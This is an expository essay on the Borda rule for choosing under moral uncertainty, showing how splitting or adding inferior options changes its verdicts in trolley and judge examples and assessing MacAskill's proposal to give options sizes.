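# The option-individuation problem for the Borda rule under moral uncertainty

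## Why would anyone settle moral uncertainty with a Borda count?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, rather than about the facts. Someone may know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know whether she owes it to anyone. The Borda rule is one proposal for how to choose under moral uncertainty. It comes from voting theory, is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, and scores each option by how many other options rank below it and above it. The philosopher William MacAskill adapted it for people who divide their belief among several moral theories that only rank the options. One objection to the rule, the option-individuation problem, is that describing one option as two changes the scores, sometimes by enough to change the winner.

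MacAskill first argued for the Borda rule in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and developed the argument in a 2016 article in *Mind*. There he likens moral uncertainty to a voting problem and argues for the rule on that basis. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) takes most of a chapter from the article. The thesis already contains the whole argument, and the book repeats it with small corrections, one of which concerns how much the argument proves.

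### Where expected choiceworthiness gives out

Alice has £20, which she could spend on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. In this example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice knows all the relevant facts and is unsure only about how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, given here as a percentage. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strongly that theory supports choosing it. Alice wants to know how appropriate each option is, meaning how good it is to choose in light of all her moral uncertainty.

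Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, doubt that there is any such further question. The usual reply is a case like Jane's. She would enjoy the foie gras and the risotto equally, and she thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't certain. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animal welfare in fact has no moral value.

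The default approach to moral uncertainty borrows from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the theory with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. The first will certainly bring partial relief, worth 90. One of the other two is a perfect cure, worth 100, and the other is fatal, worth −100, but she cannot tell which is which. Each risky drug has an expected utility of 50% × 100 + 50% × (−100) = 0, so she ought to prescribe the first, even though she is certain that it is not the best of the three.

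Maximising expected choiceworthiness means doing the same calculation with moral theories in place of medical possibilities. Suppose Alice has 10% credence in a demanding theory on which donating is better than the meal by ten units, and 90% credence in a lenient theory on which the meal is better by one. Weighted by credence, donating comes out ahead, 1 to 0.9, because the difference between the options is so much larger on the less likely theory.

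That sum requires differences in choiceworthiness to have sizes within each theory, and the unit to be the same across theories. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that either condition holds in general. They illustrate the first doubt with Kant's view, on which murder is less choiceworthy than lying, and lying is less choiceworthy than failing to aid someone in need. They think there is no answer, even a rough one, to whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to aid. A theory that ranks options without settling how much better one is than another is merely ordinal.

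Any numbers in the right order can represent a merely ordinal ranking. Failing to aid, lying and murder could get 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 30, 2 and 1. Suppose someone has 50% credence in Kant's theory and 50% in a rival on which lying is four units better than failing to aid. With the first set of numbers she should lie, since the rival's gap of four outweighs Kant's gap of one. With the second set she should not, since Kant's gap is now 28, even though his theory has not changed.

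For many theories, one can measure the gaps between options by looking at how the theory ranks gambles. If a utilitarian theory ranks saving one person for certain equally with a 50% chance of saving two others, then the gap between saving nobody and saving one is as large as the gap between saving one and saving two. This method works only if the theory's ranking of gambles obeys certain axioms. One of them, continuity, requires some probability at which lying is as choiceworthy as a gamble between failing to aid and murder. No such probability exists for a Kantian who would not accept even the smallest risk of murder to avoid a lie. In his thesis, MacAskill adds that some theories do not rank gambles at all, such as those that judge an act by its actual consequences.

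All this makes it plausible that merely ordinal theories exist, and the book claims no more than that. In *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), the economist Klaus Nehring also allows that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal", and he treats combining them as a problem of rational decision for one person rather than of ethics or politics.

### Theories as voters

Several philosophers had thought the failure of the sum could not be overcome. In 1996 Edward Gracely concluded that one should follow the theory most likely to be right. Jacob Ross thought that if theories were not comparable, practical reason would be nearly impotent. MacAskill and colleagues answer that election officials face much the same difficulty when they count ranked ballots. A ballot shows that a voter prefers one candidate to another but not by how much, and nobody has a common unit for different voters' preferences,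 yet elections still produce winners.

We can treat each theory as a voter, its ranking of the options as a ballot, and our credence in it as the weight of its vote. Unlike in ordinary elections, the votes are weighted and strategic voting isn't a concern. In real elections, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview about the thesis that he prefers a different rule for actual elections, partly because the Borda rule is so vulnerable to this. A person weighing moral theories already knows how each one ranks her options, so she doesn't have to worry about false ballots.

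An option's Borda score on one theory is the number of options that rank below it minus the number that rank above it. Its credence-weighted Borda score is the sum of those scores over all theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory:

score of X = sum over theories of credence × (number below X − number above X)

The higher an option's credence-weighted score, the more appropriate it is. Many textbooks score an option on each theory by counting only the options ranked below it. MacAskill and colleagues also subtract the number ranked above it, because of ties. If a theory ranks A first and B and C equal second, counting only the options below gives a total of 2 points, compared with 3 for a theory that ranks the three without ties. The theory with the tie therefore gets less voting power for no good reason. With the subtraction, the points on every theory add up to zero.

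There is another way to reach the same score, and the objection from splitting options is easiest to follow with it in hand. Take two options, X and Y. The pairwise margin of X over Y is the credence that X is more choiceworthy than Y, minus the credence that Y is more choiceworthy than X. In X's Borda score, Y contributes one point on each theory that ranks X above Y, minus one on each that ranks Y above X, and nothing where they are level. Weight those points by credence and add them up, and the result is the margin of X over Y. Do this for every Y and the whole score is there:

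score of X = sum of X's pairwise margins over all the other options

Every option on the list therefore enters the score of every other option exactly once.

### The judge and the crowd

The case that carries most of the intuitive weight appears in both the thesis and the book. Julia, a judge, is very confident that the man before her is innocent of murder. A crowd outside wants him convicted. She can pass a verdict of guilty (A), call for a retrial (B) or pass a verdict of innocent (C). If she acquits him now, the crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would end in acquittal at a later date, with a much smaller risk of a riot. Her credences are:

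- 35% in a form of utilitarianism, which ranks A > B > C
- 34% in a form of common-sense morality, which ranks B > C > A
- 31% in a deontological theory, one built on duties and prohibitions, which ranks C > B > A

My Favourite Theory is the policy of following the most likely theory. Here, that means convicting an innocent man because of a theory with 35% credence. Choosing the option most likely to be right leads to the same choice, A, which has a 35% chance of being right, compared with 34% for B and 31% for C.

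The Borda rule selects the retrial, B. If we count only the options ranked below each option, as MacAskill and colleagues do in their calculation, A gets 35 × 2 = 70, B gets 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134, and C gets 34 + 31 × 2 = 96. The margins, in percentage points, give the same order.

| Option | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (guilty) | – | −30 | −30 | −60 |
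| B (retrial) | +30 | – | +38 | +68 |
| C (innocent) | +30 | −38 | – | −8 |

Julia is certain that the retrial is at least second best, and it is barely less likely than conviction to be best. It seems perverse to ignore that information. The rankings alone support the retrial, without relying on readers' rough knowledge of how bad a riot is, which a merely ordinal theory is not supposed to supply. Her credence favours the retrial (B) over A by 65% to 35%, and over C by 69% to 31%.

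Julia's predicament is a weak argument for the Borda rule in particular, though. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place some fraction s. Then A scores 35 and B scores 34 + 66s, so B wins if s is greater than 1/66. The Borda rule sets s at 1/2. The predicament is a reason to give second places some weight, but little reason to choose that weight over any other above 1/66.

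My Favourite Theory has a further defect, similar to the Borda rule's problem with individuating options, which is that its verdicts depend on how finely theories are individuated. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who follows utilitarianism because she has 60% credence in it and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory. If she then notices that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, each with 30%, the other theory becomes her favourite and her verdict flips. Her Borda scores stay the same if both versions rank the options alike, because the two 30% credences together contribute as much as the original 60%. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects instead that My Favourite Theory sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, on every theory in which the person has any credence. He finds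 that the Borda rule has the same problem, so this objection gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Updating Consistency and Cancellation

Cases can mislead, and the main argument for the Borda rule is more general. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that his key reason for preferring the rule was a condition he calls Updating Consistency, which says that more credence in a theory must not make the result worse according to that theory. Suppose a theory ranks X above Y, and X is more appropriate than Y. If the person raises her credence in that theory and lowers her other credences in proportion, X must still be more appropriate than Y. It is hard to see what could justify violating this condition. When all the theories are merely ordinal, the only information available is where each theory ranks an option and how much credence the person has in the theory.

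The Borda rule meets the condition because each option's new score is a weighted average of its old score and its score on the theory that gained credence. X was ahead of Y on both, so it is ahead on any average of the two. If Julia hears a good argument for deontology and raises her credence in it from 31% to 54%, her credences in the other two theories fall to about 23.3% and 22.7%. The retrial's score then drops from 68 to about 45, while acquittal's rises from −8 to about 61, putting it in the lead. This is a change in the right direction, since deontology ranks acquittal first.

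Many voting rules fail this test, including all Condorcet extensions, the rules that pick an option with a positive margin over every other whenever there is one. The rules that pass include the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and add them up. In the thesis, MacAskill cited a 1988 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin as showing that only scoring rules pass. The book limits this claim to voting systems that are plausible and commonly discussed. The correction was needed, because someone who adopts the entire ranking of her likeliest theory passes too. If a different theory becomes the likeliest, it must be the one whose credence she raised, and both theories rank X above Y. The condition therefore doesn't rule out following a favourite theory, so the argument against doing so has to come from Julia's case.

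It also does not single out the Borda rule among scoring rules. Choosing the option most likely to be right is itself a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for any other. MacAskill and colleagues exclude it by requiring that a higher place always earn strictly more points than a lower one. That still leaves infinitely many ways to space the points, so they add a second condition, Cancellation. It says that if, for every pair of options, the person thinks each is equally likely to be more choiceworthy than the other, then all the options are equally appropriate. To show that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition, both the thesis and the book rely on H. P. Young's 1974 axiomatisation, which derives the rule from general conditions on voting.

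A three-option example shows why. Suppose someone has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A > B > C and 50% in one that ranks C > B > A. Every pairwise margin is zero, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each get the average of the first-place and last-place scores, while B gets the second-place score under both theories. The three options tie only if the second-place score is exactly halfway between the other two, which gives the Borda rule's even steps. Conversely, the Borda rule satisfies Cancellation because its scores are sums of margins, so if the margins are all zero, the scores are too.

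Someone might dispute that B is no better than A or C in this example. B is the safe choice, never best and never worst, and a cautious person may well prefer it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this caution is the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion, and that anyone who is neutral about risk when maximising expected choiceworthiness should be neutral here as well. The reply is fair, but they hold risk neutrality only as a default. Elsewhere in the book they say they are open to Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Someone who adopted that alternative would lose their reason for accepting Cancellation, and with it the step from scoring rules in general to the Borda rule.

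## How does splitting an option change what the Borda rule recommends?

The philosopher Graham Oddie pressed the objection with a trolley problem, which MacAskill and colleagues work through in their book. An out-of-control train is heading for five people who are working on the track. Sophie can do nothing (A). She can flick a switch (B), which would send the train down another track and kill one worker there. Or she can push a large man onto the track (C), which would kill him and stop the train. Her credences are:

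- 40% in utilitarianism, which ranks B > C > A
- 30% in a simple form of Kantianism, which ranks A first and B and C level below it
- 30% in a sophisticated form of Kantianism, which ranks A > B > C

Sophie has 60% credence that doing nothing (A) is better than flicking the switch (B) and 40% credence that it is worse, so A's margin over B is 20 percentage points. A's margin over pushing (C) is also 20 points. She has 70% credence that flicking is better than pushing and 30% credence that they are equally good, so B's margin over C is 70 points.

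| Option | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | – | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| B (flick) | −20 | – | +70 | +50 |
| C (push) | −20 | −70 | – | −90 |

Flicking the switch wins, 50 to 40. But suppose the switch can move left or right, and either movement sends the train down the same side track. All three theories rank the two flicks equally, and their rankings are otherwise unchanged.

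| Option | Margin over A | Margin over left flick | Margin over right flick | Margin over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | – | +20 | +20 | +20 | +60 |
| Flick left | −20 | – | 0 | +70 | +50 |
| Flick right | −20 | 0 | – | +70 | +50 |
| C (push) | −20 | −70 | −70 | – | −160 |

Doing nothing now wins, 60 to 50. Under the Borda rule, Sophie should save the five if the switch can move only one way, but let them die if it can move two ways.

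### What a copy does to the scores

Because a Borda score is a sum of margins, listing an option twice counts every other option's margin over it twice. Doing nothing has a margin of 20 over flicking the switch, so listing a second flick adds another 20 to the score for doing nothing. Pushing loses another 70. Each flick stays at 50, because its margin over the other is zero. Doing nothing therefore replaces flicking the switch in first place.

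If the list has n ways of flicking and m ways of pushing, doing nothing scores 20n + 20m and each flick scores 70m − 20. Suppose Sophie could also push the man with either hand. Then n and m are both 2, and flicking wins again, 120 to 80. With four ways of flicking, flicking and doing nothing would tie at 120, and with five, doing nothing would win.

Doing nothing can also be split, since Sophie could stand still or walk away. Each way of doing nothing lowers the score of every flick by 20 points. With k ways of doing nothing, flicking leads by 50m − 20n − 20k, which is positive exactly when ways of pushing make up more than two-sevenths of the list. Pushing can never win, because its margins over both alternatives are negative, but the number of ways to push helps decide between the other two.

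Sophie's credences are close to the boundary, but splitting an option can also change the verdict for credences further from it. Suppose she divides whatever credence she doesn't give to utilitarianism equally between the two Kantian theories. With one way to flick the switch, flicking wins if her credence in utilitarianism is above about 38.5%. With two ways, she needs about 41.2%, and the threshold approaches 50% as the number of ways increases. If her credence were 48%, it would take 17 ways of flicking the switch to change the verdict.

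In other cases, copying makes no difference. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) says that one option ordinally dominates another if it has the larger margin over every option on the list, counting an option's margin over itself as zero. Copying options already on the list cannot then reverse the order of the two, since every copy adds more to the first one's score than to the second's. Julia's retrial nearly meets this condition. Its margins are larger than those of the other two verdicts, except that retrial and acquittal have the same margin over conviction. Copies of conviction therefore add equally to the scores of retrial and acquittal, and retrial still wins however many ways she has to convict, retry or acquit. This weakness of the Borda rule therefore doesn't show up in the case that most strongly supports it.

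### Clones in elections

Voting theorists already knew about the effect. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, calls two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one never changes whether a clone wins or whether any particular other candidate wins. The Borda rule fails this test. In one of Tideman's examples, with 48 voters, the winner beats a certain clone by 14 votes. When that clone is removed, the winner is a different candidate, who loses to it by 18.

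Sophie's two flicks fall just outside Tideman's definition of clones, because simple Kantianism ranks pushing as tied with both. They are, however, what he calls "perfect clones", candidates that no voter distinguishes between. In the wider sense that matters for moral uncertainty, a clone is any added option that every theory ranks as tied with, or right next to, an existing one.

The more familiar problem with similar candidates is vote-splitting. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, a clone takes votes from the candidate it resembles. When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won a two-way contest by 23 to 13.

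Under the Borda rule, adding Charlotte to the ballot could have backfired on Tideman. Suppose Michelle's supporters ranked Charlotte second and everyone else ranked Michelle second. Without Charlotte, Michelle scores 10 and Tideman −10. With her, Michelle scores 24 and Tideman −20. Tideman points out that a candidate gains under the Borda rule when another candidate is added whom every voter ranks immediately below the first. Michelle's friends would therefore have had a reason to nominate someone slightly less popular than she was.

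The moral counterpart is a slightly worse version of an option. Suppose that flicking the switch to the right would also graze a bystander's hand, so that every theory ranks it just below flicking left. Sophie has no reason to flick right, yet adding this option makes flicking left beat doing nothing by 90 points, 150 to 60, whereas adding an exact copy made flicking lose by 10. Or suppose that the switch moves only one way, but Sophie could also stand by and shout an insult at the workers, which every theory ranks just below standing by quietly. Doing nothing then beats flicking, 140 to 30.

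Nehring points out that adding enough suitably chosen inferior options can make any option the Borda winner, so long as no other option is better on every ranking. He calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to such additions and to clones.

Sophie might try to avoid this by counting options as one when every theory ranks them equally. That would work for the original two flicks, but not once any theory ranks one above the other, as in the case of the grazed hand. Tideman considered a broader remedy for elections, in which the count begins by identifying clones and holding a contest among them to eliminate all but one. He found it unsatisfying because the results would change abruptly between sets of ballots that contain clones and sets that narrowly don't.

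### Variance voting has the same fault

Merely ordinal theories aren't the only ones affected. MacAskill and colleagues propose a different rule, variance voting, for theories that do settle how much better one option is than another but have no common unit. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its options from their mean choiceworthiness. Variance voting stretches or shrinks each theory's scale until all the theories have the same variance, and then maximises expected choiceworthiness. The aim is to give each theory an equal say, apart from differences in credence. In the book's example there are two theories and four options:

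| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so they need no rescaling. If the decision-maker splits D into two options with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. To make them equal again, she has to shrink the second theory's scale relative to the first's, which gives the second theory less influence than before.

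This can change the decision. With 39% credence in Theory 1, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12 before the split. After the split, once she has rescaled both theories to a variance of 1, A beats D by about 1.66 to 1.65. But the effect is small here. The credence in Theory 1 at which A overtakes D falls from 40% to about 38.7%, and adding more copies of D would never bring it below about 37%.

Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal is immune to splitting. It treats the best available option as equally choiceworthy on every theory, and likewise the worst, which gives all the theories the same range. In the example, both ranges are 18 before and after the split, since an exact copy can't be better than the best option or worse than the worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) discusses six ways of rescaling theories,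 and Lockhart's is the only one that does not involve an average over the options. An average depends on how often each value occurs, so copying an option can change it. The Borda rule has the same weakness, because the option with the highest sum of margins is also the one with the highest average margin.

Lockhart's method ignores everything between the best option and the worst, which is a serious drawback. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have the same range across everything she might do, lying is as bad on the first theory as forcing those 10 billion people to live in agony is on the second, so her 1% credence is enough to rule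 out the lie. The method also could not help Sophie with the trolley, since a merely ordinal theory has no range to equalise.

### How many options does Sophie have?

It can sometimes be reasonable to let a new option affect the comparison between two old ones. Nehring allows that an added option can bring information that bears on the others. When theories only rank options, finding a third option between two others is the nearest thing to evidence of a gap between them, and utilitarianism does rank pushing between flicking and doing nothing. The second flick offers no such evidence, because it ties with the first in every ranking. The same people live and die whichever way the switch moves, so the two flicks don't differ in any way that is morally relevant under any of the theories.

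MacAskill and colleagues find it bizarre that it should matter to Sophie whether the switch moves one way or two. They also find it bizarre that, if it moves two ways, it should matter whether she counts them as one option or two. The second problem is more damaging, because the rule then gives two verdicts on a single situation. It is also awkward for anyone who rejects My Favourite Theory on the grounds that its verdicts depend on how finely one individuates theories.

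Elections don't usually raise the second problem. Charlotte's nomination changed the result, but once nominations had closed, there were clearly three candidates. MacAskill suggested to Muehlhauser, in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, that voting theorists may have given every candidate the same weight because doing so seemed obviously right.

There is no obvious way to count acts. Suppose someone flips a switch, and in doing so turns on a light and alerts a burglar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Donald Davidson held that she performs one action under three descriptions. Alvin Goldman individuated acts more finely and counted several. According to *Act individuation and basic acts*, the main intuitive argument against the finer count is that it multiplies actions beyond necessity.

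Sophie could settle that dispute and still not know how many options she has. Davidson's three descriptions apply to a single performance, whereas flicking left and flicking right exclude each other, so Davidson and Goldman could agree that they are different acts. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the options on a list are mutually exclusive and together cover everything the person could do. Sophie therefore can't list "flick the switch" alongside "flick the switch left", but she can list flicking as one option or split it by direction, by which hand she uses, or by whether she flicks now or a second later. For the Borda rule to give the same verdict on all of these lists, it needs more information than the rankings and credences provide, and MacAskill and colleagues propose adding a size for each option.

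## Does giving each option a size solve the problem?

Drinking tea tomorrow seems a bigger option than drinking tea with your left hand at 3pm tomorrow, because it leaves more open. MacAskill gave Muehlhauser this example to explain his repair of the Borda rule, an idea he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. The repair gives each option a size. The sizes add up to 1, and if someone splits an option, the parts share its size. Such an assignment is called a measure. Land area works the same way, since fencing a field into two doesn't create more land.

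An option's Borda score on a theory is now the total size of the options below it minus the total size of the options above it. In terms of margins, each rival counts in proportion to its size:

score of X = sum over the other options Y of (size of Y × margin of X over Y)

MacAskill and colleagues give each of Sophie's three options in the trolley case a size of 1/3, then split the option of flicking the switch in two.

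| Option | Size before | Score before | Size after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | 1/3 | 13⅓ | 1/3 | 13⅓ |
| B (flick) | 1/3 | 16⅔ | 1/6 left, 1/6 right | 16⅔ each |
| C (push) | 1/3 | −30 | 1/3 | −30 |

With the measure, the scores are a third of the original ones both before and after the split, because each flick counts half as much as the single flick did and neither has any margin over the other. An uneven split would also leave the scores unchanged. The measure solves the problem for variance voting too. In the four-option example, if D's two halves have size 1/8 each, both theories keep their variance of 54.

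Giving options sizes can also help when there are infinitely many of them. Sophie could flick the switch at any instant in the next few seconds, so she may have infinitely many options, and it may then make no sense to subtract the number of options above a given option from the number below it. Their sizes can still have a finite total. For example, if the options below some option have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, those sizes add up to 1/2.

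MacAskill and colleagues also use the measure to answer a charge of double standards, since they fault My Favourite Theory for depending on how one individuates theories. They say that a measure solves the Borda rule's problem in a principled way, and that they can't see how one would solve My Favourite Theory's. They are right about My Favourite Theory. Credences already serve as something like sizes for theories, and splitting a theory splits its credence, but the result still depends on the splitting because My Favourite Theory follows only the theory with the largest credence. However, a person facing a decision already has credences, but needs a way to assign sizes to her options.

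### The size of an option that cannot win

According to MacAskill and colleagues, it would make no difference to their argument if Sophie's three options had unequal sizes. That is true of splitting, but the sizes can change the winner. The earlier formula for flicking's lead still holds, with sizes in place of counts. If a, b and c are the sizes of doing nothing, flicking and pushing, flicking leads by

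50c − 20a − 20b = 70c − 20

because the sizes add up to 1. For flicking to win, pushing, which can't win itself, must again take up more than 2/7 of the total, or about 28.6%. A third is enough and a quarter is not.

If Sophie divides her remaining credence equally between the two Kantian theories, the verdict depends on the size of pushing whenever her credence in utilitarianism is between 20% and 50%, not only at 40%. At 30%, flicking wins if pushing takes up more than about 62% of the total size. At 45%, flicking wins if pushing takes up more than about 14%. The verdict in Julia's case doesn't depend on the options' sizes, just as it didn't change when options were copied.

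### A slightly worse copy

The measure protects Sophie against the effects of splitting an option only when every theory ranks the parts equally. It fails when she could also shout an insult at the workers while standing by, a kind of split that MacAskill and colleagues don't consider. The quiet and insulting versions each get half the size of doing nothing, which is 1/6. Standing by quietly has a margin of 100 points over the insulting version, which adds 100 × 1/6 = 16⅔ to its score and raises it from 13⅓ to 30. Flicking has the same margin over both versions as it had over doing nothing, so its score stays at 16⅔ and it loses.

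The insult changes the verdict once it takes up more than a tenth of the size of doing nothing. So Nehring's complaint that inferior additions can sway the Borda rule also applies to the repaired rule.

A defender could reply that this split adds morally relevant detail. Every theory ranks insulting people who are about to die below keeping quiet, so "do nothing" had no definite place in the rankings while it covered both. On this view, Sophie should keep dividing her options until no theory ranks one way of carrying out an option above another. Any further split would only produce options that tie exactly with each other on every theory, and the measure handles such ties.

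Giving each option a size is a good reply to the complaint that one situation gets two verdicts, but it doesn't help when the situation itself changes. Suppose Sophie is gagged. If she stands by, she can only do so quietly, and under the rule she should flick the switch. If she takes the gag off, under the rule she should let the five die, because she could now insult them as well. Whether she can speak matters to whether she should shout, but under none of her theories is it a reason for or against flicking the switch.

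Flicking has inferior versions too, such as the one that grazes a bystander's hand. If each inferior version ranks just below the good version of the same option, the verdict depends on the total size of each option's inferior versions, and doing nothing wins whenever its total exceeds flicking's by more than 1/30.

### Where would the sizes come from?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who replied to MacAskill in 2019, doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant empirical features of a situation from affecting the verdict. MacAskill deliberately leaves the choice of measure open. He thinks our intuitive grasp of an option's size is enough for practical purposes. It may be enough for the tea, but Sophie can't use it to determine whether pushing takes up 28% of her options or 29%, and those two figures give opposite verdicts.

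The simplest definition gives every option on the list the same size. That is the original rule, with the original problem.

A more promising idea is to measure the range of bodily movements that would count as carrying out an option. One of MacAskill's own candidates extends this to a uniform measure over the possible positions and velocities of every particle. Splitting an option then does no harm, but the physical layout of the scene can change which option wins. Suppose that 40% of the movements open to Sophie amount to doing nothing, 30% to flicking and 30% to pushing. Flicking wins by one point. Now someone puts up a railing in front of the large man, so that a third of the movements that would have pushed him no longer reach him and count as doing nothing instead. Pushing falls to 20%, and doing nothing wins by six points, so the railing has made it wrong for Sophie to flick a switch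 somewhere else. And 40% is probably far too low for doing nothing, since almost any movement she might make leaves both the switch and the man alone. If doing nothing takes up more than 5/7 of the total, flicking can't win.

MacAskill and colleagues say that an option's size need not be Sophie's credence that she will choose it, and there is good reason not to define it that way. A gentle person, who would almost certainly never push anyone, would have to do nothing, while someone with the same moral beliefs and a 30% chance of pushing the man should flick the switch. The rule would also undermine its own advice, because if Sophie became certain that she would flick the switch, flicking would have size 1 and doing nothing would beat it by 20 points.

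MacAskill suggests instead using the probability a person would assign to each possibility before she had any evidence. This doesn't depend on Sophie's character, but nobody knows what it is. Another of his candidates is based on the length of the shortest description of a possible world in some fixed language. The sizes could then depend on the choice of language.

The measure that deals best with the original example gives one unit to each group of options that every theory ranks as tied. Left and right flicks share a unit, so it doesn't matter which ways the switch moves or how Sophie lists her options. But a small change in her credences can split a group. Suppose she comes to have 0.1% credence in a theory that ranks flicking left first, then flicking right, then pushing, then doing nothing. The two flicks are no longer tied on every theory, so there are four groups instead of three,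 and pushing's share falls from a third to a quarter. Doing nothing now beats flicking left by about 14.9 to 12.6. Sophie should therefore do nothing because she gained a little credence in a theory that ranks doing nothing last. Updating Consistency, the main argument for the Borda rule, forbids this kind of change.

These tests show that additivity is easy to satisfy. It is harder to find an additive measure that is unaffected by railings and switch designs and doesn't depend on which theories Sophie takes seriously. The tests don't prove that no such measure exists.

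### Does the rule smuggle in cardinal values?

Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule treats merely ordinal theories as if they were cardinal, that is, as if the differences between their options had sizes. If an option's score is the number of options below it, the option third from last gets exactly twice as many points as the one second from last. Tarsney asks why it should get exactly twice as many if the theory's ranking contains no information about gaps.

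In elections there is a fair answer, because voters have stronger and weaker preferences, and ranks may be a rough guide to them. The economist Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, counts this in the rule's favour. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict, because it makes the result insensitive to how intense people's preferences are. He relaxes the condition just enough to allow for intensities, and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed condition and several other axioms. A merely ordinal moral theory, by contrast, has no intensities for the ranks to reflect. Nehring likewise regards psychological strength of preference as irrelevant under moral uncertainty.

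MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda scores represent choiceworthiness, and offer them only as a way to reach a decision. They have a point, because the scores are sums of pairwise margins, and a margin needs nothing beyond credences and rankings. But adding the margins up means deciding how much each comparison counts, and this brings something very like gaps back in. On utilitarianism, flicking outscores doing nothing by 1 + c, where c is again the size of pushing, because pushing ranks between them. On simple Kantianism, doing nothing is ahead by 1, and on sophisticated Kantianism by 1 − c. Weighted by credence, these differences give flicking a lead of

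40(1 + c) − 30 − 30(1 − c) = 70c − 20

which is the formula from before. Making pushing bigger widens the utilitarian gap and narrows one of the Kantian gaps, although no theory has changed its view of flicking or of doing nothing. Tarsney's two objections therefore meet in the measure. It sets the gaps, and nothing in the theories says what they should be.

Tarsney finds the cardinal assumption even clearer in how MacAskill handles ties. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose rescaling each ordinal theory's Borda scores to have the same variance, so that they can be combined with cardinal theories. As Tarsney says, a ranking has no variance until someone assigns numbers to it. The rescaling changes nothing when no theory has ties, but simple Kantianism ranks flicking and pushing equally, so its scores must be raised by about 15% to match the variance of the others. If each option has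 a size of one third, doing nothing then beats flicking by about 16.4 to 15.1, which reverses the verdict in MacAskill and colleagues' own trolley example even though no option has been split.

### Narrow and Broad

So far, each option's size has been its share of the options Sophie actually has. Rules that score options this way are Narrow, while Broad rules score each option against all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues take these terms from the economist Amartya Sen. A Broad Borda rule would remove the trouble with the gag and the railing. Insulting the workers and pushing the man are conceivable whether or not Sophie can do them, so their sizes would be the same in every decision.

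The usual argument for Broad rules comes from cases like Jason's. He is a manager choosing between three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a graduate with a strong CV, and C is a young Black man from a poor background who has other offers open to him. Jason's credences are:

- 30% in a form of virtue theory, which ranks A > B > C
- 30% in a form of non-consequentialism, which ranks B > C > A
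- 40% in a form of consequentialism, which ranks C > A > B

A leads B by 40 points, B leads C by 20, and C leads A by 40. If each option has a size of one third, C wins with a score of 6⅔, ahead of A on 0 and B on −6⅔. When A withdraws, B wins, because Jason still has 60% credence that B is better than C. B would also win with A still available if A's size were below a fifth and B and C shared the rest equally.

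This violates Contraction Consistency, the condition that removing options that aren't among the most appropriate must not change which options are most appropriate. Some violations look irrational, as in an example MacAskill gave Muehlhauser. A diner prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry, but switches to strawberry when he learns that the restaurant also has chocolate. He might pay to find out whether chocolate is on the menu even though he won't order it.

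MacAskill and colleagues are not persuaded by the usual arguments for Contraction Consistency here. One is that a person who violates it could pay for a series of swaps that leaves her worse off than when she started. In response, they cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with cyclic preferences are not open to this kind of exploitation. Another is that violations invite tactical voting, which is no concern here. MacAskill has also offered a positive defence of violating Contraction Consistency. He argues that while A is available, the majority for B over C carries little weight, because even larger majorities favour A over B and C over A. Once A is removed, the cycle disappears and the majority for B over C counts.

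That is a reasonable account of Jason's decision, but it doesn't cover Sophie's. If the large man walks away, pushing is no longer an option, and the Narrow rule switches from flicking to doing nothing. A circle of majorities can't explain why she should have flicked while he was there, because doing nothing has a margin of 20 points over each alternative.

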